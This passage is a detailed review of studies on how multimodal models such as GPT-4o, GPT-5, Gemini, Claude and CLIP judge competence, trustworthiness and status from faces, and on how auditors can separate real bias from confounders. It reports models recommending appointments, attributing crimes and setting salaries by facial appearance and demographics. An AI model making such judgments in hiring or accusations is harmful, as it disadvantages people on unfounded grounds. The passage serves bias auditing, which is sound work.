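The test with rhesus macaques is more convincing on this point, because GPT-4o had almost certainly never seen character ratings of the animals. The test used five monkeys rated nice and five rated mean. GPT-4o judged each of the 25 nice-mean pairs six times and made the expected choice in 66% of the 150 trials. But each monkey appeared in 30 trials, so one odd-looking animal could have changed the result considerably.

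### Accusations, appointments and newer models

For the crime questions, GPT-4o chose which of two people was more likely to be a serial killer, to be arrested for human trafficking or to defraud the public with a Ponzi scheme. It chose the less trustworthy-looking person in 68.70% of 540 trials. The experiment shows that GPT-4o will answer some accusatory questions based on a face. It can't show how often the model refuses, because Lehr and colleagues had tried a larger set of questions beforehand and dropped those that GPT-4o would not answer.

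The researchers worded the decision questions as if they had to make the choice themselves, asking which person they should hire as president of a large Midwestern university, whose technology startup they should invest in, and who should manage their retirement savings. They then repeated the competence and decision experiments with three newer models.

| Model | Competence, 2 SD apart | Competence, all pairs | Decisions, 2 SD apart | Decisions, all pairs |
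|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.00% | 87.83% | 48.33% | 75.19% |
| GPT-5 | 84.00% | 94.33% | 91.11% | 97.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 87.00% | 95.67% | 76.67% | 87.04% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.50% | 89.00% | 69.49% | 89.41% |

When making decisions, all three newer models relied on faces more than GPT-4o did, even though they reason in writing before answering, which might have led them to recognise that a face is no guide to who would run a university well. GPT-5 chose the competent-looking person even more often when recommending an appointment than when asked directly about competence.

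Reasoning may not be the cause, because the newer models probably also process images better. This would fit with the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4o being widest for the faces that are hardest to tell apart. Running one model with different amounts of reasoning on the same pairs would separate the two explanations.

Evidence about later models is thinner. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) covers Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL 235B. It estimates how strongly each model associates features such as a smile or eyeglasses with a trustworthy face. For eyeglasses, the estimate was 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.65 for Gemini 3 Flash. But the ranges with a 50% chance of containing the true values overlap (0.14 to 0.47 for Claude and 0.25 to 0.83 for Gemini), so the two models may not differ.

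In Lehr and colleagues' decision experiments, the model saw only two faces, so the results show that a face can settle a choice between otherwise equal people, but not how much it would matter if one had a better employment record. A small pilot in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) suggests that models may sometimes ignore the picture. The researchers had considered giving multimodal chat models the same candidate evaluations as their human participants, and tested the set-up with images unrelated to the task. The models could identify the images' contents but did not consistently use them in their hiring judgments. The researchers dropped the plan and treat the pilot as a check on their procedure rather than as evidence. Even so, an auditor should confirm that a model uses the photograph at all before taking equal scores as a sign of fairness.

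### Where the human rate comes from

Lehr and colleagues describe GPT-4o's bias on competence as possibly amplified, because they estimate that people would make the expected choice only 62.65% of the time. No one gave people the forced-choice task, so they used an earlier study in which people rated the same faces for competence on a nine-point scale. They converted those ratings into estimated choices with a method based on L. L. Thurstone's law of comparative judgment (1927).

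Thurstone assumed that the impression a face makes is not fixed. It varies around an average, following a bell curve, and someone comparing two faces picks whichever makes the stronger impression at that moment. If faces A and B have average ratings a and b, and the ratings of each face have the same standard deviation s, then in the simplest version

probability of choosing A over B = Φ((a − b) / (s√2))

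where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. The √2 is there because both impressions vary.

Suppose A's average rating is 5.4, B's is 4.6, and the standard deviation is 1.75. The difference of 0.8, divided by 1.75 × √2 ≈ 2.47, is 0.32, and Φ(0.32) is about 63%. So an estimate near 63% means the two faces' average ratings differ by much less than individual ratings of the same face do.

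This simple version can underestimate how consistently people would choose, because some raters give everyone high marks and others give everyone low marks. These differences widen the spread of the ratings but don't matter when one person compares two faces side by side. If raters' scores for the two faces in the example correlated at 0.5, the correct divisor would be 1.75 instead of 2.47, and the rate would rise to about 68%. Lehr and colleagues call their human comparisons "demonstrations rather than precise comparisons".

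### A stronger bias or a steadier one

Even if 62.65% is right for one person, it may be the wrong figure to compare with a model, because the average of many people's ratings favours the expected face far more consistently than any of the raters does. The average of 30 independent raters varies √30 ≈ 5.5 times less than a single rating. In the example, the difference of 0.8 points stays the same, but the standard deviation falls from 1.75 to 0.32. The calculation becomes

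0.8 / (0.32 × √2) ≈ 1.77, and Φ(1.77) ≈ 96%

Thirty people who would each choose the competent-looking face about 63% of the time would choose it about 96% of the time if they pooled their ratings, even though none of them had become more biased.

By the same calculation, GPT-4o's 87.83% matches an average of about 13 people, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 89.00% about 14, GPT-5's 94.33% about 24 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview's 95.67% about 28. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* gives some reason to expect a model to behave like an average, because it argues that a model's rating of a face reflects an average over the descriptions in its training data.

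Lehr and colleagues also checked their result with ratings. GPT-4o rated each version of three of the base faces 50 times on the nine-point scale. The degree of morphing explained 81.01% of the variance in its ratings but only 3.59% of the variance in people's. This comparison has the same weakness, since disagreement between raters counts as unexplained variance for people and has no equivalent for a single model. If all the unexplained variance in the human ratings were independent from rater to rater, averaging 30 people's ratings would raise 3.59% to about 53%, and matching GPT-4o's 81% would take about 115 people.

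Averaging also seems to be only part of the explanation because the number of people whose average would match GPT-4o varies with how far apart the faces are. For faces 2 SD apart, where Lehr and colleagues put the human rate at 60.44%, GPT-4o matches an average of about four people. For faces 6 SD apart, where the human rate is 64.00%, it matches an average of about 33. If GPT-4o behaved like the average of a fixed number of people, that number should be the same for every pair.

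People also often rated the most extreme faces as less competent than more moderate ones, while GPT-4o consistently rated the extreme faces as the most competent. Averaging ratings removes disagreement between raters but keeps any pattern they share. Suppose people make the expected choice 70% of the time on eight pairs and 33% of the time on two others, where the more extreme face puts them off. Their overall rate would be about 63%. An average of 30 raters would make the expected choice nearly always on the eight pairs and almost never on the two, for an overall rate of 80% rather than 96%.

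GPT-4o therefore probably both averages and exaggerates human judgments. Its judgments are steadier than any one person's, and it extends the link between certain features and competence to extreme faces that people find less convincing. The newer models exaggerate less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the expected choice on competence slightly less often at 6 SD (92.50%) than at 4 SD (96.00%), and Gemini 3 Flash Preview's decisions showed a similar drop.

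Lehr and colleagues leave it to future research to distinguish stronger bias from greater uniformity. They also suggest that people may hide their real judgments to look fair, in which case the human rate would be too low and the model would reflect human bias more accurately. This is plausible for questions about murder or trafficking, which have no human comparison, but less so for a mild question about the competence of a computer-generated face.

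### How to tell them apart

The most direct test would be to show people the same pairs and have them make the same forced choices, several times each. An auditor could then compare the model with individual people and with majority votes from groups of different sizes. A model that merely resembles a crowd would match the majority vote on each pair, including pairs where people prefer the less extreme face.

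Ratings can also show whether a model exaggerates, if the auditor looks at how far they rise between two versions of a face rather than how much variance the morphing explains. Suppose people's average rating rises from 4.6 to 5.4. Averaging more people reduces the scatter but leaves the rise at 0.8 points. If a model's ratings also rise by 0.8 points, with very little scatter, the model is more consistent than a person but not more biased. If they rise by 3 points, it exaggerates. Morphing would explain most of the variance in both cases. Because models can use a scale differently from people, the auditor should also collect ratings of something visible, such as age, and check whether the model's ratings differ more between faces than people's do. Lehr and colleagues have published their raw data, so part of this analysis needs no new experiment.

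To test effects on decisions, an auditor could ask a model to choose between two job candidates, giving the more competent-looking one less experience and varying the gap across trials. Suppose a typical person is equally likely to choose either candidate when the less competent-looking one has one extra year of experience. Pooling many people's judgments makes the switch between candidates more abrupt, but it still happens at about one year. A model that switches only at four years gives the face more weight relative to experience than people do. Running the same résumés without photographs would show how much the model values a year of experience.

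A model that only reproduces the average human judgment can still do more harm than a typical interviewer. For example, two equally qualified candidates might apply to the same ten employers. If ten interviewers decide independently and each has a 63% chance of preferring the competent-looking candidate, the other candidate has about a 99% chance of being preferred at least once. If every employer follows a system that prefers the competent-looking candidate 97% of the time, as GPT-5 did, that chance falls to about 26%. It is even lower if all ten use the same model, because the model tends to repeat its choices.

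### What the prompts and faces leave open

The prompts told the models to rely on their instincts when unsure. A forced choice already prevents a model from answering that a face shows nothing about competence, and this instruction further discourages that objection. The nine-point ratings also require a judgment, so they do not solve the problem. Lehr and colleagues recommend repeating the experiments without the instruction and in more realistic conditions.

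*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) steers the model more openly by telling it to approximate how people in society might judge others, even if those judgments reflect stereotypes. It then asks which of two people the model would feel more comfortable approaching for directions. A stereotyped answer may simply be a correct prediction of public opinion. Lehr and colleagues' decision questions are closer to real use because they ask for a recommendation.

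The experiments did not vary the race or gender of the faces, so they do not directly measure demographic gaps. They still raise a concern about gender, because earlier research found that faces people rate as more competent also look more masculine. A model that simply favored masculine faces would produce many of the same results. An auditor would need faces that differ in apparent competence but not in apparent masculinity to check this.

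A safeguard against favouring men may not stop a model from favouring masculine features. Lehr and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4o associated male-dominated professions with men but did not rate male candidates more highly when advising on hiring. Developers seem to have addressed that well-known bias specifically, but the correction did not extend to faces.

*FairLens* (2026), a benchmark that uses real face photographs, could help fill this gap. It tests judgments in hiring, law and healthcare and distinguishes unequal outcomes from unsupported reasoning.

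Steven Lehr, the lead author, works at Cangrade, a hiring-assessment firm that could benefit from the article's warning to employers against using language models to select candidates. The data and transcripts are public, which makes the results easier for others to check. Independent replication matters more for the claim of exaggeration because, unlike the main finding, it depends on a subtle analysis.

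### Changing attractiveness with a filter

Gulati and colleagues tested the halo effect by changing the attractiveness of faces in photographs. They used photographs of 462 people, most from the Chicago Face Database and the rest from FACES, which includes young, middle-aged and old adults. Each person appeared once as photographed and once with a beauty filter from a popular selfie app. They tested seven open models with 4 to 13 billion parameters: Gemma 3, Phi 3.5, DeepSeek-VL2, Molmo, Qwen2-VL, Pixtral and LLaVA 1.5.

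The 91 forced-choice scenarios covered 39 pairs of jobs, 41 pairs of traits and 11 pairs of conditions, such as "rich" or "poor". Gulati and colleagues counted a scenario as showing attractiveness bias if a model's answers differed significantly between the filtered and unfiltered photographs. To test for the halo effect, they used the 33 scenarios that paired a good trait with a bad one.

The paper's abstract reports that attractiveness affected decisions in 86.2% of scenarios on average, with a halo effect in 94.8% of the relevant ones. The detailed results give 83.8% and 92.6%, which match the averages of the seven models' individual results. The 92.6% includes four cases, three for DeepSeek and one for Qwen2, in which the filter made the good trait less likely. Without them, the halo figure is about 91%.

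These percentages measure how widespread the effect is, not how large. With hundreds of faces in each condition, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Phi 3.5 chose "accepting" over "racist" 99% of the time without the filter and 100% with it, and this change counts as much toward the percentages as the far larger ones in the table below. The table, based on Gulati and colleagues' extended results, gives the average share of answers naming the good trait, first without the filter and then with it.

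| Model | "Trustworthy" over "untrustworthy" | "Confident" over "insecure" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 48% → 79% | 39% → 69% |
| Phi 3.5 | 46% → 61% | 43% → 90% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 72% → 80% | 57% → 87% |
| Molmo | 66% → 76% | 54% → 81% |
| Qwen2-VL | 64% → 78% | 40% → 69% |
| Pixtral | 67% → 87% | 42% → 82% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 76% → 93% | 39% → 84% |

The filter changed attributions of confidence by at least 27 percentage points in every model. It changed attributions of trustworthiness less, and the results also depended on the wording of the options. When the options were "honest" and "sleazy", the filter made no significant difference for Molmo or Qwen2, and it slightly lowered DeepSeek's share of "honest" answers. An auditor who tested only one pair of words could reach quite different conclusions about the strength of the halo effect, depending on the pair.

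The study does not test for exaggeration, because the people who rated the photographs did not answer the same forced-choice questions as Gemma. The change in Gemma's answers, from 48% to 79%, might be larger or smaller than the change the filter would produce in people's answers.

### What the filter holds fixed and what it changes

Comparing attractive people with unattractive people mixes attractiveness with everything else that differs between them. The filter avoids most of this problem because both photographs show the same person in the same clothes against the same background. People rated 96.1% of the faces as more attractive with the filter, and none as less attractive. The filter did not significantly affect how people perceived gender or race.

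Gulati and colleagues describe attractiveness as the only difference between the two photographs, "with minimal confounds", but they acknowledge in their discussion that beauty filters also make people look younger and make facial features more alike across racial groups. A model that preferred younger faces could therefore appear to prefer attractive ones. *StylisticBias* (2026) attributes most social biases in multimodal models to a few visual cues, so a single change, such as smoother skin, may produce much of the effect.

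A change in apparent expression may also explain the result. The people in the photographs had neutral expressions, but Molmo chose "happy" over "sad" in 9% of answers without the filter and 37% with it, and LLaVA's share rose from 5% to 30%. This could be the halo effect itself, or the filter could slightly change the mouth or eyes, making a neutral face look more cheerful and therefore more trustworthy.

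An auditor could check these explanations with edits that make people look younger but not more attractive, and edits that smooth the image without changing the face. The auditor could also use the existing human ratings. If attractiveness is the explanation, a model's answers should change most for the people whose attractiveness ratings rose most, even among those whose apparent age changed by the same amount.

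In the job scenarios, the AI model had to guess which of two jobs the person in the photograph had, for example whether they were a model or a makeup artist. A changed answer shows that the filter affected this guess, but doesn't establish that it would affect a decision such as whether to hire the person.

### Gender, age and race in the same scenarios

The models' answers also differed significantly by gender in 76.45% of scenarios on average, by age in 69.23% and by race in 62.32%. In scenarios built on gender stereotypes about jobs, such as "doctor" or "nurse", the answers differed significantly in 93.2% of cases, and every significant difference followed the stereotype. In scenarios built on racial stereotypes about jobs, they differed significantly in 35.7% of cases, and 93.3% of those differences followed the stereotype. The models were least likely to call White people "immigrant"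 or "foreign" and most likely to use those words for Indian people. They called Black people "educated" least often, though this effect was small.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that attractiveness influences the models about as much as gender, age and race do. The percentages of significant results cannot establish that, because the tests used different numbers of photographs. The gender test used all 924, the race test used 600 split among six groups, and the age test used 324 split among three. Tests with fewer photographs miss more real differences, so race could matter as much as gender and still produce fewer significant results.

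In all seven models, the filter changed the answers more for women than for men. It also widened the differences between men and women in all but Qwen2 and Pixtral. It reduced racial differences in Phi 3.5, Molmo and Pixtral, perhaps because it made the faces more alike. An auditor who tested a model only on filtered or heavily retouched portraits, which are common on professional profiles, could therefore find more gender bias and less racial bias than with plain photographs.

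## Choosing faces that separate race, gender and age from other differences

A model may score two groups of faces differently because the photographs differ in something other than race, gender or age. Suppose a model gives every smiling face a 5 for trustworthiness and every other face a 3, and nothing else affects its score. An auditor tests it on 100 photographs from each of two groups. In group A, 70 people are smiling, and in group B, 40 are. The average scores are

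group A: 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.4

group B: 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8

The auditor would find a gap of 0.6 in favour of group A, even though the model gives the same score to any two people with the same expression. Smiling is a confounder because it affects the score and is more common in one group's photographs.

Confounding can also hide a real bias. If the same model added 0.6 to the score of every face in group B, both groups would average 4.4 and the auditor would find no gap. Yet whenever two people from different groups had the same expression, the model would give the higher score to the person in group B.

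If a dataset labels which faces are smiling, an auditor can remove the effect of smiling by comparing smiling faces only with other smiling faces. Lighting, camera angle, clothing and image quality can also differ between groups, and matching faces on these requires labels too, but few datasets label them all.

A gap caused by smiling can still harm people. If members of group B smile less in the photographs they upload, a product built on this model will give them lower scores. To estimate that harm, the auditor needs photographs like the ones users upload. Testing whether the model responds to race itself requires faces that differ in race and as little else as possible.

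### What each kind of photograph controls

FairFace and UTKFace are collections of real photographs labeled by race, gender and age. FairFace has 108,501 images, balanced across seven racial categories and two genders, and UTKFace has 23,708. Neither has labels for facial expression. Balancing the number of images keeps one group from dominating the set, but people in some groups may still smile more often than people in others. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues argue in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* that tests on such collections fail to separate bias in the algorithm from bias in the dataset.

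Studio photographs, such as those in the Chicago Face Database, keep clothing, expression and background the same but are somewhat less realistic. The groups still contain different people, so they may also differ in attractiveness or in how cheerful their resting faces look. The Chicago set has only about 50 East Asian men, so a few unusual faces could noticeably shift that group's average.

Counterfactual faces avoid this by showing the same face in several versions, such as a Black and a White one. The auditor compares versions of one image, so anything they share cannot cause a difference in score. The cost is that software has to make the change, and it may alter more than the auditor intended. (The faces that Lehr and colleagues used were also altered by software, but to vary how competent or trustworthy a person looked rather than the person's race or gender.)

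### How the CausalFace images came about

*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan, 2023) introduced a set of counterfactual faces to test software that decides whether two photographs show the same person. Hausladen and colleagues later used these faces to test CLIP and named the set CausalFace.

Liang and colleagues used a generator that turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. They sampled 100,000 faces and had a classifier label the race and gender of each. They then found the boundary that best separated the number lists of faces labelled male from those of faces labelled female. Moving a face's numbers straight across that boundary makes the face look more male or more female, and the same method works for race. They made six versions of each starting face, a man and a woman for each of three races (East Asian, Black and White).

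They generated 1,000 starting faces this way. A human annotator picked 300 whose six versions looked realistic and matched the intended groups, and an algorithm then chose 100 with varied facial geometry. They varied each of the resulting 600 faces one attribute at a time, producing nine other ages, nine other expressions from frowning to smiling, seven other lighting conditions and four other head angles. With the original, that makes 30 images per face and 18,000 in all.

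Liang and colleagues had nine people rate images for age, expression, skin tone, gender and how artificial they looked. In every demographic group, the raters judged more than 70% of the images to be probably or certainly real. The ratings also followed the intended changes in age, expression and gender. Liang and colleagues report 123,000 ratings of single images, enough for about 13,700 images at nine ratings each, so some of the 18,000 images that Hausladen and colleagues used probably went unrated.

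### How much each attribute moves CLIP's scores

Hausladen and colleagues tested OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 with their neutral-baseline score, averaged over several captions and trait words. They took words for warmth and competence from the stereotype content model, and others from the ABC model, a newer theory with three dimensions: agency (power and status), beliefs (progressive or conservative) and communion (close to warmth). Each end of an ABC dimension had its own words, so each face had eight scores.

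To compare the attributes, they sampled pairs of images that differed in only one attribute, such as a younger and an older version of the same face. They recorded the absolute difference between the two scores for 1,000 pairs on each of the eight dimensions. Smiling changed the scores significantly more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age. The largest differences came from switching to another starting face of the same race and gender.

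Race and gender can still matter despite that last result, because their effects may be smaller but more consistent. Suppose that switching to another starting face raises the score by 0.02 half the time and lowers it by 0.02 the other half, while changing a face from White to Black always lowers it by 0.01. The first change is twice as large but averages out to zero over many faces, while the second leaves every Black face 0.01 lower.

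The ranking of attributes also depends on how far the researchers varied each one. The expressions ranged from a frown to a broad smile, and some of the lighting came from below, which looks unnatural. With only faint smiles and ordinary lighting, age might have ranked first. Even so, the result is a good reason to distrust small demographic gaps measured with photographs that aren't labeled for expression.

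Smiling generally raised the scores for favourable words and lowered those for unfavourable ones. This was clearest for agency, where scores for words such as "powerful" correlated at −0.99 with scores for words such as "powerless" across the ten expressions. For communion the correlation was −0.54, which was not statistically significant with only ten expressions. Scores for progressive and conservative words rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.90, so a higher "progressive" score for smiling faces is weak evidence of which politics CLIP associates with a smile.

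### The results for Black women's faces

Black women's faces had the most extreme scores. They had the lowest competence score of the six groups when frowning and the highest when smiling most broadly. Smiling also raised their scores for warmth and favourable communion words more steeply than any other group's. An audit using only neutral expressions would have missed how strongly this group's scores depend on expression.

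Frowning Black women had the lowest score on seven of the eight dimensions, including the unfavourable communion words, such as "dishonest" and "threatening". Favourable and unfavourable trait words both seem to fit these faces poorly compared with the neutral caption, so CLIP does not simply associate the faces with bad traits. The agency scores are better evidence of an unfavourable impression, because frowning Black women scored lowest on words such as "powerful" but not on words such as "powerless". Hausladen and colleagues had no list of unfavourable competence words, so the low competence score could reflect either an impression of incompetence or a poor fit with trait words in general.

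Asian men had the highest scores for favourable agency words, conservative words and unfavourable communion words. Smiling lowered the unfavourable communion score for men, as expected, but raised it for Asian and Black women. Hausladen and colleagues suggest testing whether people show a similar difference, since earlier research on how people judge honesty had not found one.

Competence scores fell with age for White women and most steeply for Black women, while men's stayed roughly level. On warmth, Black women scored lowest in middle age, when White women scored highest. One earlier study of human raters had found that White women seem less warm in middle age than when young, so CLIP did not simply reproduce the human pattern.

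### Why the age pattern is missing from web photographs

Hausladen and colleagues repeated the age analysis on 38,744 FairFace images and 14,630 UTKFace images of Asian, Black and White people aged 20 or over. They did not find the distinctive pattern for Black women in either set, and they conclude that uncontrolled differences in expression, lighting and pose probably hid it.

Random differences are a weak explanation, because averaging over many photographs removes most of their effect. Some other difference could cancel a real pattern only if it varied with the combination of age, race and gender. For instance, middle-aged Black women might smile more in these photographs than younger ones, which would raise their warmth scores where CausalFace shows a dip. Neither dataset has the labels needed to check this.

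The pattern may instead come from the generator. If it gives Black women's faces a slight frown as it ages them, CLIP's scores will change with apparent age, even if they would not for photographs of real women. An auditor could test the first explanation by labelling expressions in FairFace and comparing only photographs with the same expression, and the second by repeating the analysis with another generator.

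Broader racial differences did appear in all three sets. On average, Asian faces matched the trait captions better than Black faces did, by 0.68 standard deviations in CausalFace, 0.64 in FairFace and 0.60 in UTKFace. Hausladen and colleagues' remark that demographic biases are "no longer apparent" in the web photographs is therefore too broad. But these figures were calculated without subtracting the match with a neutral caption, so part of the difference may reflect how well the faces fit captions about people in general.

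Hausladen and colleagues cite the similar averages as evidence that CausalFace images are realistic enough for their study. The averages support using CausalFace for broad comparisons, but they can't show that the generator ages every group correctly, because two sets of faces can have the same averages and still differ in details such as how each group ages.

### What the synthetic faces leave uncertain

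Hausladen and colleagues warn against generalising from a single CLIP model. The results of Wolfe and colleagues give a specific reason for caution, because the models whose judgments of trustworthiness resembled people's were trained on far more captions than OpenAI's CLIP. Hausladen and colleagues call CLIP's judgments human-like mainly because smiling made them more favourable, but they did not compare its scores with people's trait ratings of the same faces.

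The study treats race as three categories and gender as two. "Asian" means East Asian in CausalFace, but for FairFace the researchers combined East and Southeast Asian faces, so the sets do not match exactly. CausalFace varies age with only one expression, lighting condition and head angle, so researchers can't use it to test, for example, whether a smile would offset the decline in older Black women's competence scores.

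A generator may also add stereotypes. The directions for race and gender in CausalFace depend on which faces the classifier labelled as Black, White or East Asian, and on any feature that tended to accompany those labels, such as a hairstyle. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can change attributes other than the intended one. Hausladen and colleagues found that the Asian versions had the lightest backgrounds and the White versions the darkest. The differences were small, but they also found that lighting affects CLIP's scores about as much as age does, so brightness may account for part of the racial gaps.

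Human raters can catch unwanted changes only if they are asked about them. Liang and colleagues did not ask about attractiveness, so if the White version of a face looked more attractive than the Black version, a halo effect could be mistaken for a racial preference. Hausladen and colleagues describe the raters as diverse because they were recruited worldwide, but Liang and colleagues say they could not ensure that the raters came from different regions.

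### Changing only the face in a real photograph

An auditor can avoid fully synthetic pictures by editing real ones. Haodong Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*. They chose eight photographs for each of six occupations (chief executive, doctor, lawyer, teacher, nurse and cook). They used Google's image editor Nano Banana Pro to make ten versions of each person, a man and a woman from each of five racial groups (Asian, Black, Latino, Middle Eastern and White). They instructed it to keep the clothes, background, pose, expression, lighting and approximate age, but let it change the hair where the new face would otherwise look wrong.

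The resulting set, called FOCUS, has 480 images. It leaves out the original photographs, so the researchers never compare an edited picture with an unedited one. A model might respond differently to the two because of traces of editing.

Most of the checks on the edited images were automated. On average, pixels changed more than six times as much inside the face as outside it. GPT-4o recognised the intended race and gender in 97.9% of a sample of the images. A model classified the expressions as smiling, neutral or serious, and in 12.1% of the images the expression differed from the most common one among versions of the same photograph. These checks would miss subtler changes, such as a slightly warmer smile, and they rely on models that may associate the same features with each group as the editor does.

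Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, DeepSeek-VL2 and Llama 3.2 90B Vision on three tasks. In a forced-choice task, a model saw two versions of one photograph and picked the person who seemed to earn more, be better educated or be more comfortable to approach for directions. In a multiple-choice task, it saw one image and chose a salary band or level of education. In the third task, it received a portrait, an occupation and a short biography and recommended a salary. Each occupation had 50 biographies and 80 portraits, and pairing every biography with every portrait for the same occupation gave 24,000 requests per model.

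None of the tasks asks directly about trustworthiness or competence. The question about directions is the closest to a trait impression.

### How the task changed the gaps

The gaps in the forced choices were very large. For each pair of groups, such as Black women and White men, we can measure the share of choices that went to the group the model chose more often. The table shows the average of that share over all 45 pairs.

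| Question | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Llama 3.2 | Qwen3-VL-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 93% | 92% | 89% | 88% |
| More education | 92% | 89% | 68% | 75% |
| More comfortable to approach | 68% | 72% | 76% | 79% |

A model that chose at random would score about 56% rather than 50%, because each pair of groups was compared at most 48 times and one group would usually be chosen more often by chance. All the figures in the table are well above 56%.

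When asked about income, the models mostly chose men over women. They often chose White men and rarely chose Black women, whichever group they were compared with. When asked whom to approach for directions, the models preferred women. No single ranking of groups therefore describes a model's bias, because the preferred gender depended on the question.

These percentages come from forced choices, so they do not measure how large a difference the models found between two people. They may also partly reflect the prompt, which asked for society's likely judgments, including stereotypes.

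The multiple-choice task, which did not ask for stereotypes, produced much less certain gaps than the forced choices. The researchers recalculated their results many times with different random selections of the source photographs. In the forced choices, the gender effect was distinguishable from zero in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question, and the race effect in 10 of 12. In the multiple-choice task, the average gender gap was distinguishable from zero in one of eight combinations, and the average race gap in four of eight. Salary bands were still generally higher for men than for women, and for White people than for most other groups.

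GPT-5 tended to choose men as better educated in the forced-choice task but gave women higher levels of education in the multiple-choice task. The faces were the same, so the difference must come from how the researchers asked the question. But they changed the instructions and the answer format together, so the study can't show which mattered more. Using the forced-choice instructions in the multiple-choice task would separate the two effects.

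Another problem with the multiple-choice format is that a model can choose the same option whatever the picture. DeepSeek-VL2 often did this, which made the differences between groups look small. An auditor who ranked models by these differences might mistake this for fairness.

The salary recommendations are closest to a real decision, and the evidence from them differs most between models. Across all six occupations combined, race had a statistically significant effect on Llama's recommendations but not on those of GPT-5 or Gemini. Gender had no significant overall effect for any of the three models. For GPT-5, only one of 12 tests of race or gender within an occupation was significant, which is about what chance would produce. Gemini's recommendations, however, differed significantly by race for cooks, nurses and teachers.

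Chen and colleagues found the largest racial gaps among chief executives, where some models recommended much less for people who were not White. But a few extreme answers can create a large gap in averages. With 800 recommendations per racial group, a single answer of $50 million would raise a group's average by about $62,000, or 21%, if every other answer were $300,000. The researchers acknowledge that extreme answers affected some results, so an auditor should compare medians as well.

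### How well the edits hold up

Small changes in expression do not seem to explain the answers about whom to approach. When Chen and colleagues kept only the images with the most common expression for each photograph, the groups' results had a rank correlation of 0.94 with those from the full set.

Another possible problem is that the editor may put a man's face on a woman's body. In the multiple-choice task, men's salary advantage was 0.112 on the study's scale when the edited gender matched the original photograph and 0.148 when it did not. In the matched comparison, men's faces appear with men's clothing and settings, and women's faces with women's. The mismatched comparison swaps the clothing and settings. If these had caused the advantage, it would have switched to women after the swap, but it stayed with men, so the face itself probably accounts for most of it.

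Models can also change their answers for trivial reasons. Mirroring the images changed about 18% of the answers about salary and 9% of those about education, although the gaps between groups did not change significantly. A different answer for the Black and White versions of one photograph is weak evidence of bias, because a mirror image might have changed the answer too. Evidence of bias has to come from a consistent difference across many photographs.

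Chen and colleagues re-edited two photographs per occupation with a second editor, OpenAI's GPT-5 Image, and found a similar overall spread of answers. But the direction of Gemini's gender gap in salary agreed between the two editors in only half of the comparisons, as would be expected by chance. The sample is too small to establish whether the choice of editor matters, but the result doesn't support much confidence about the direction of a gap in any one occupation.

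### Whether ordinary photographs hide bias or add to it

Hausladen and colleagues conclude that auditors need to control what else differs between photographs, as do Chen and colleagues. Hausladen and colleagues found a pattern in controlled faces that disappeared in web photographs, whereas Chen and colleagues mostly found larger differences in web photographs.

Gemini answered multiple-choice questions about the FOCUS images and about photographs from VisBias, which show different people in different settings. For each group, the comparison measured how much Gemini's answers differed from its answers for everyone. On salary, the difference was larger with VisBias for both genders and all five racial groups. For Black people, it was 19.4 with VisBias and 3.9 with FOCUS. On education, the difference was larger with VisBias for White and Asian people but smaller for Black, Latino and Middle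 Eastern people.

Clothing and background probably explain part of the larger salary differences, but the comparison does not isolate their effect. The two sets cover different occupations, and in VisBias, chance differences between the people in each group also add to the figures. In FOCUS, every group appears in the same 48 photographs, so an unusual suit or office affects all groups.

The opposite findings can both be true, because a confounder can either add to a gap or cancel it. The gap an auditor measures in ordinary photographs may therefore overstate or understate how strongly a model responds to race or gender.

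Both studies also found extreme but different results for Black women. The chat models rarely chose them as the higher earners. CLIP gave them the lowest competence scores when they frowned but the highest when they smiled broadly. FOCUS keeps each photograph's original expression, so it does not test whether a smile would change the chat models' choices. Running CLIP and the chat models on smiling and frowning versions of every FOCUS image would test whether CLIP's pattern holds in real photographs and whether the chat models share it.

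## Measuring gaps between demographic groups

Even with well-matched faces, two groups may get different average scores, and an auditor must then decide what counts as a failure. The strictest rule about gaps allows only those that chance would produce. A looser rule allows gaps up to the size found in people's ratings of the same faces. Another rule fails any model that judges a stranger's character from a photograph, regardless of its average scores.

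Suppose that people's trustworthiness ratings favour group A over group B by 0.2 standard deviations. The table shows how four models would fare.

| Model | Gap in favour of A | No gap | No larger gap than people | No trait judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the average rater | 0.2 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Favours A more than people do | 0.5 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Rates both groups equally | 0 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
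| Declines every request | None | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The right standard depends on what the scores are for. A system that forecasts how viewers will react to a campaign photograph has to reproduce the gap between groups in people's ratings, or its forecasts will be wrong. For a tool that screens job applicants, matching the public's prejudice does not justify a gap, and even if the groups' average scores are equal, each applicant's score still has no sound basis. Comparing the tool's ratings with people's still helps to show whether the model copied a bias or added to it. The auditor should choose the standard before seeing the results, since almost any model that gives ratings will fail at least one.

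### Calculating the gap

Models and people use rating scales differently, so the auditor first puts both gaps in the same unit:

standardised gap = (average for A − average for B) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the scores among faces of the same group. Suppose people rate group A 0.16 points higher on a seven-point scale, with s = 0.8. A model rates group A 0.25 points higher, with s = 0.5. Then

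people's gap: 0.16 / 0.8 = 0.2

model's gap: 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5

excess gap: 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3

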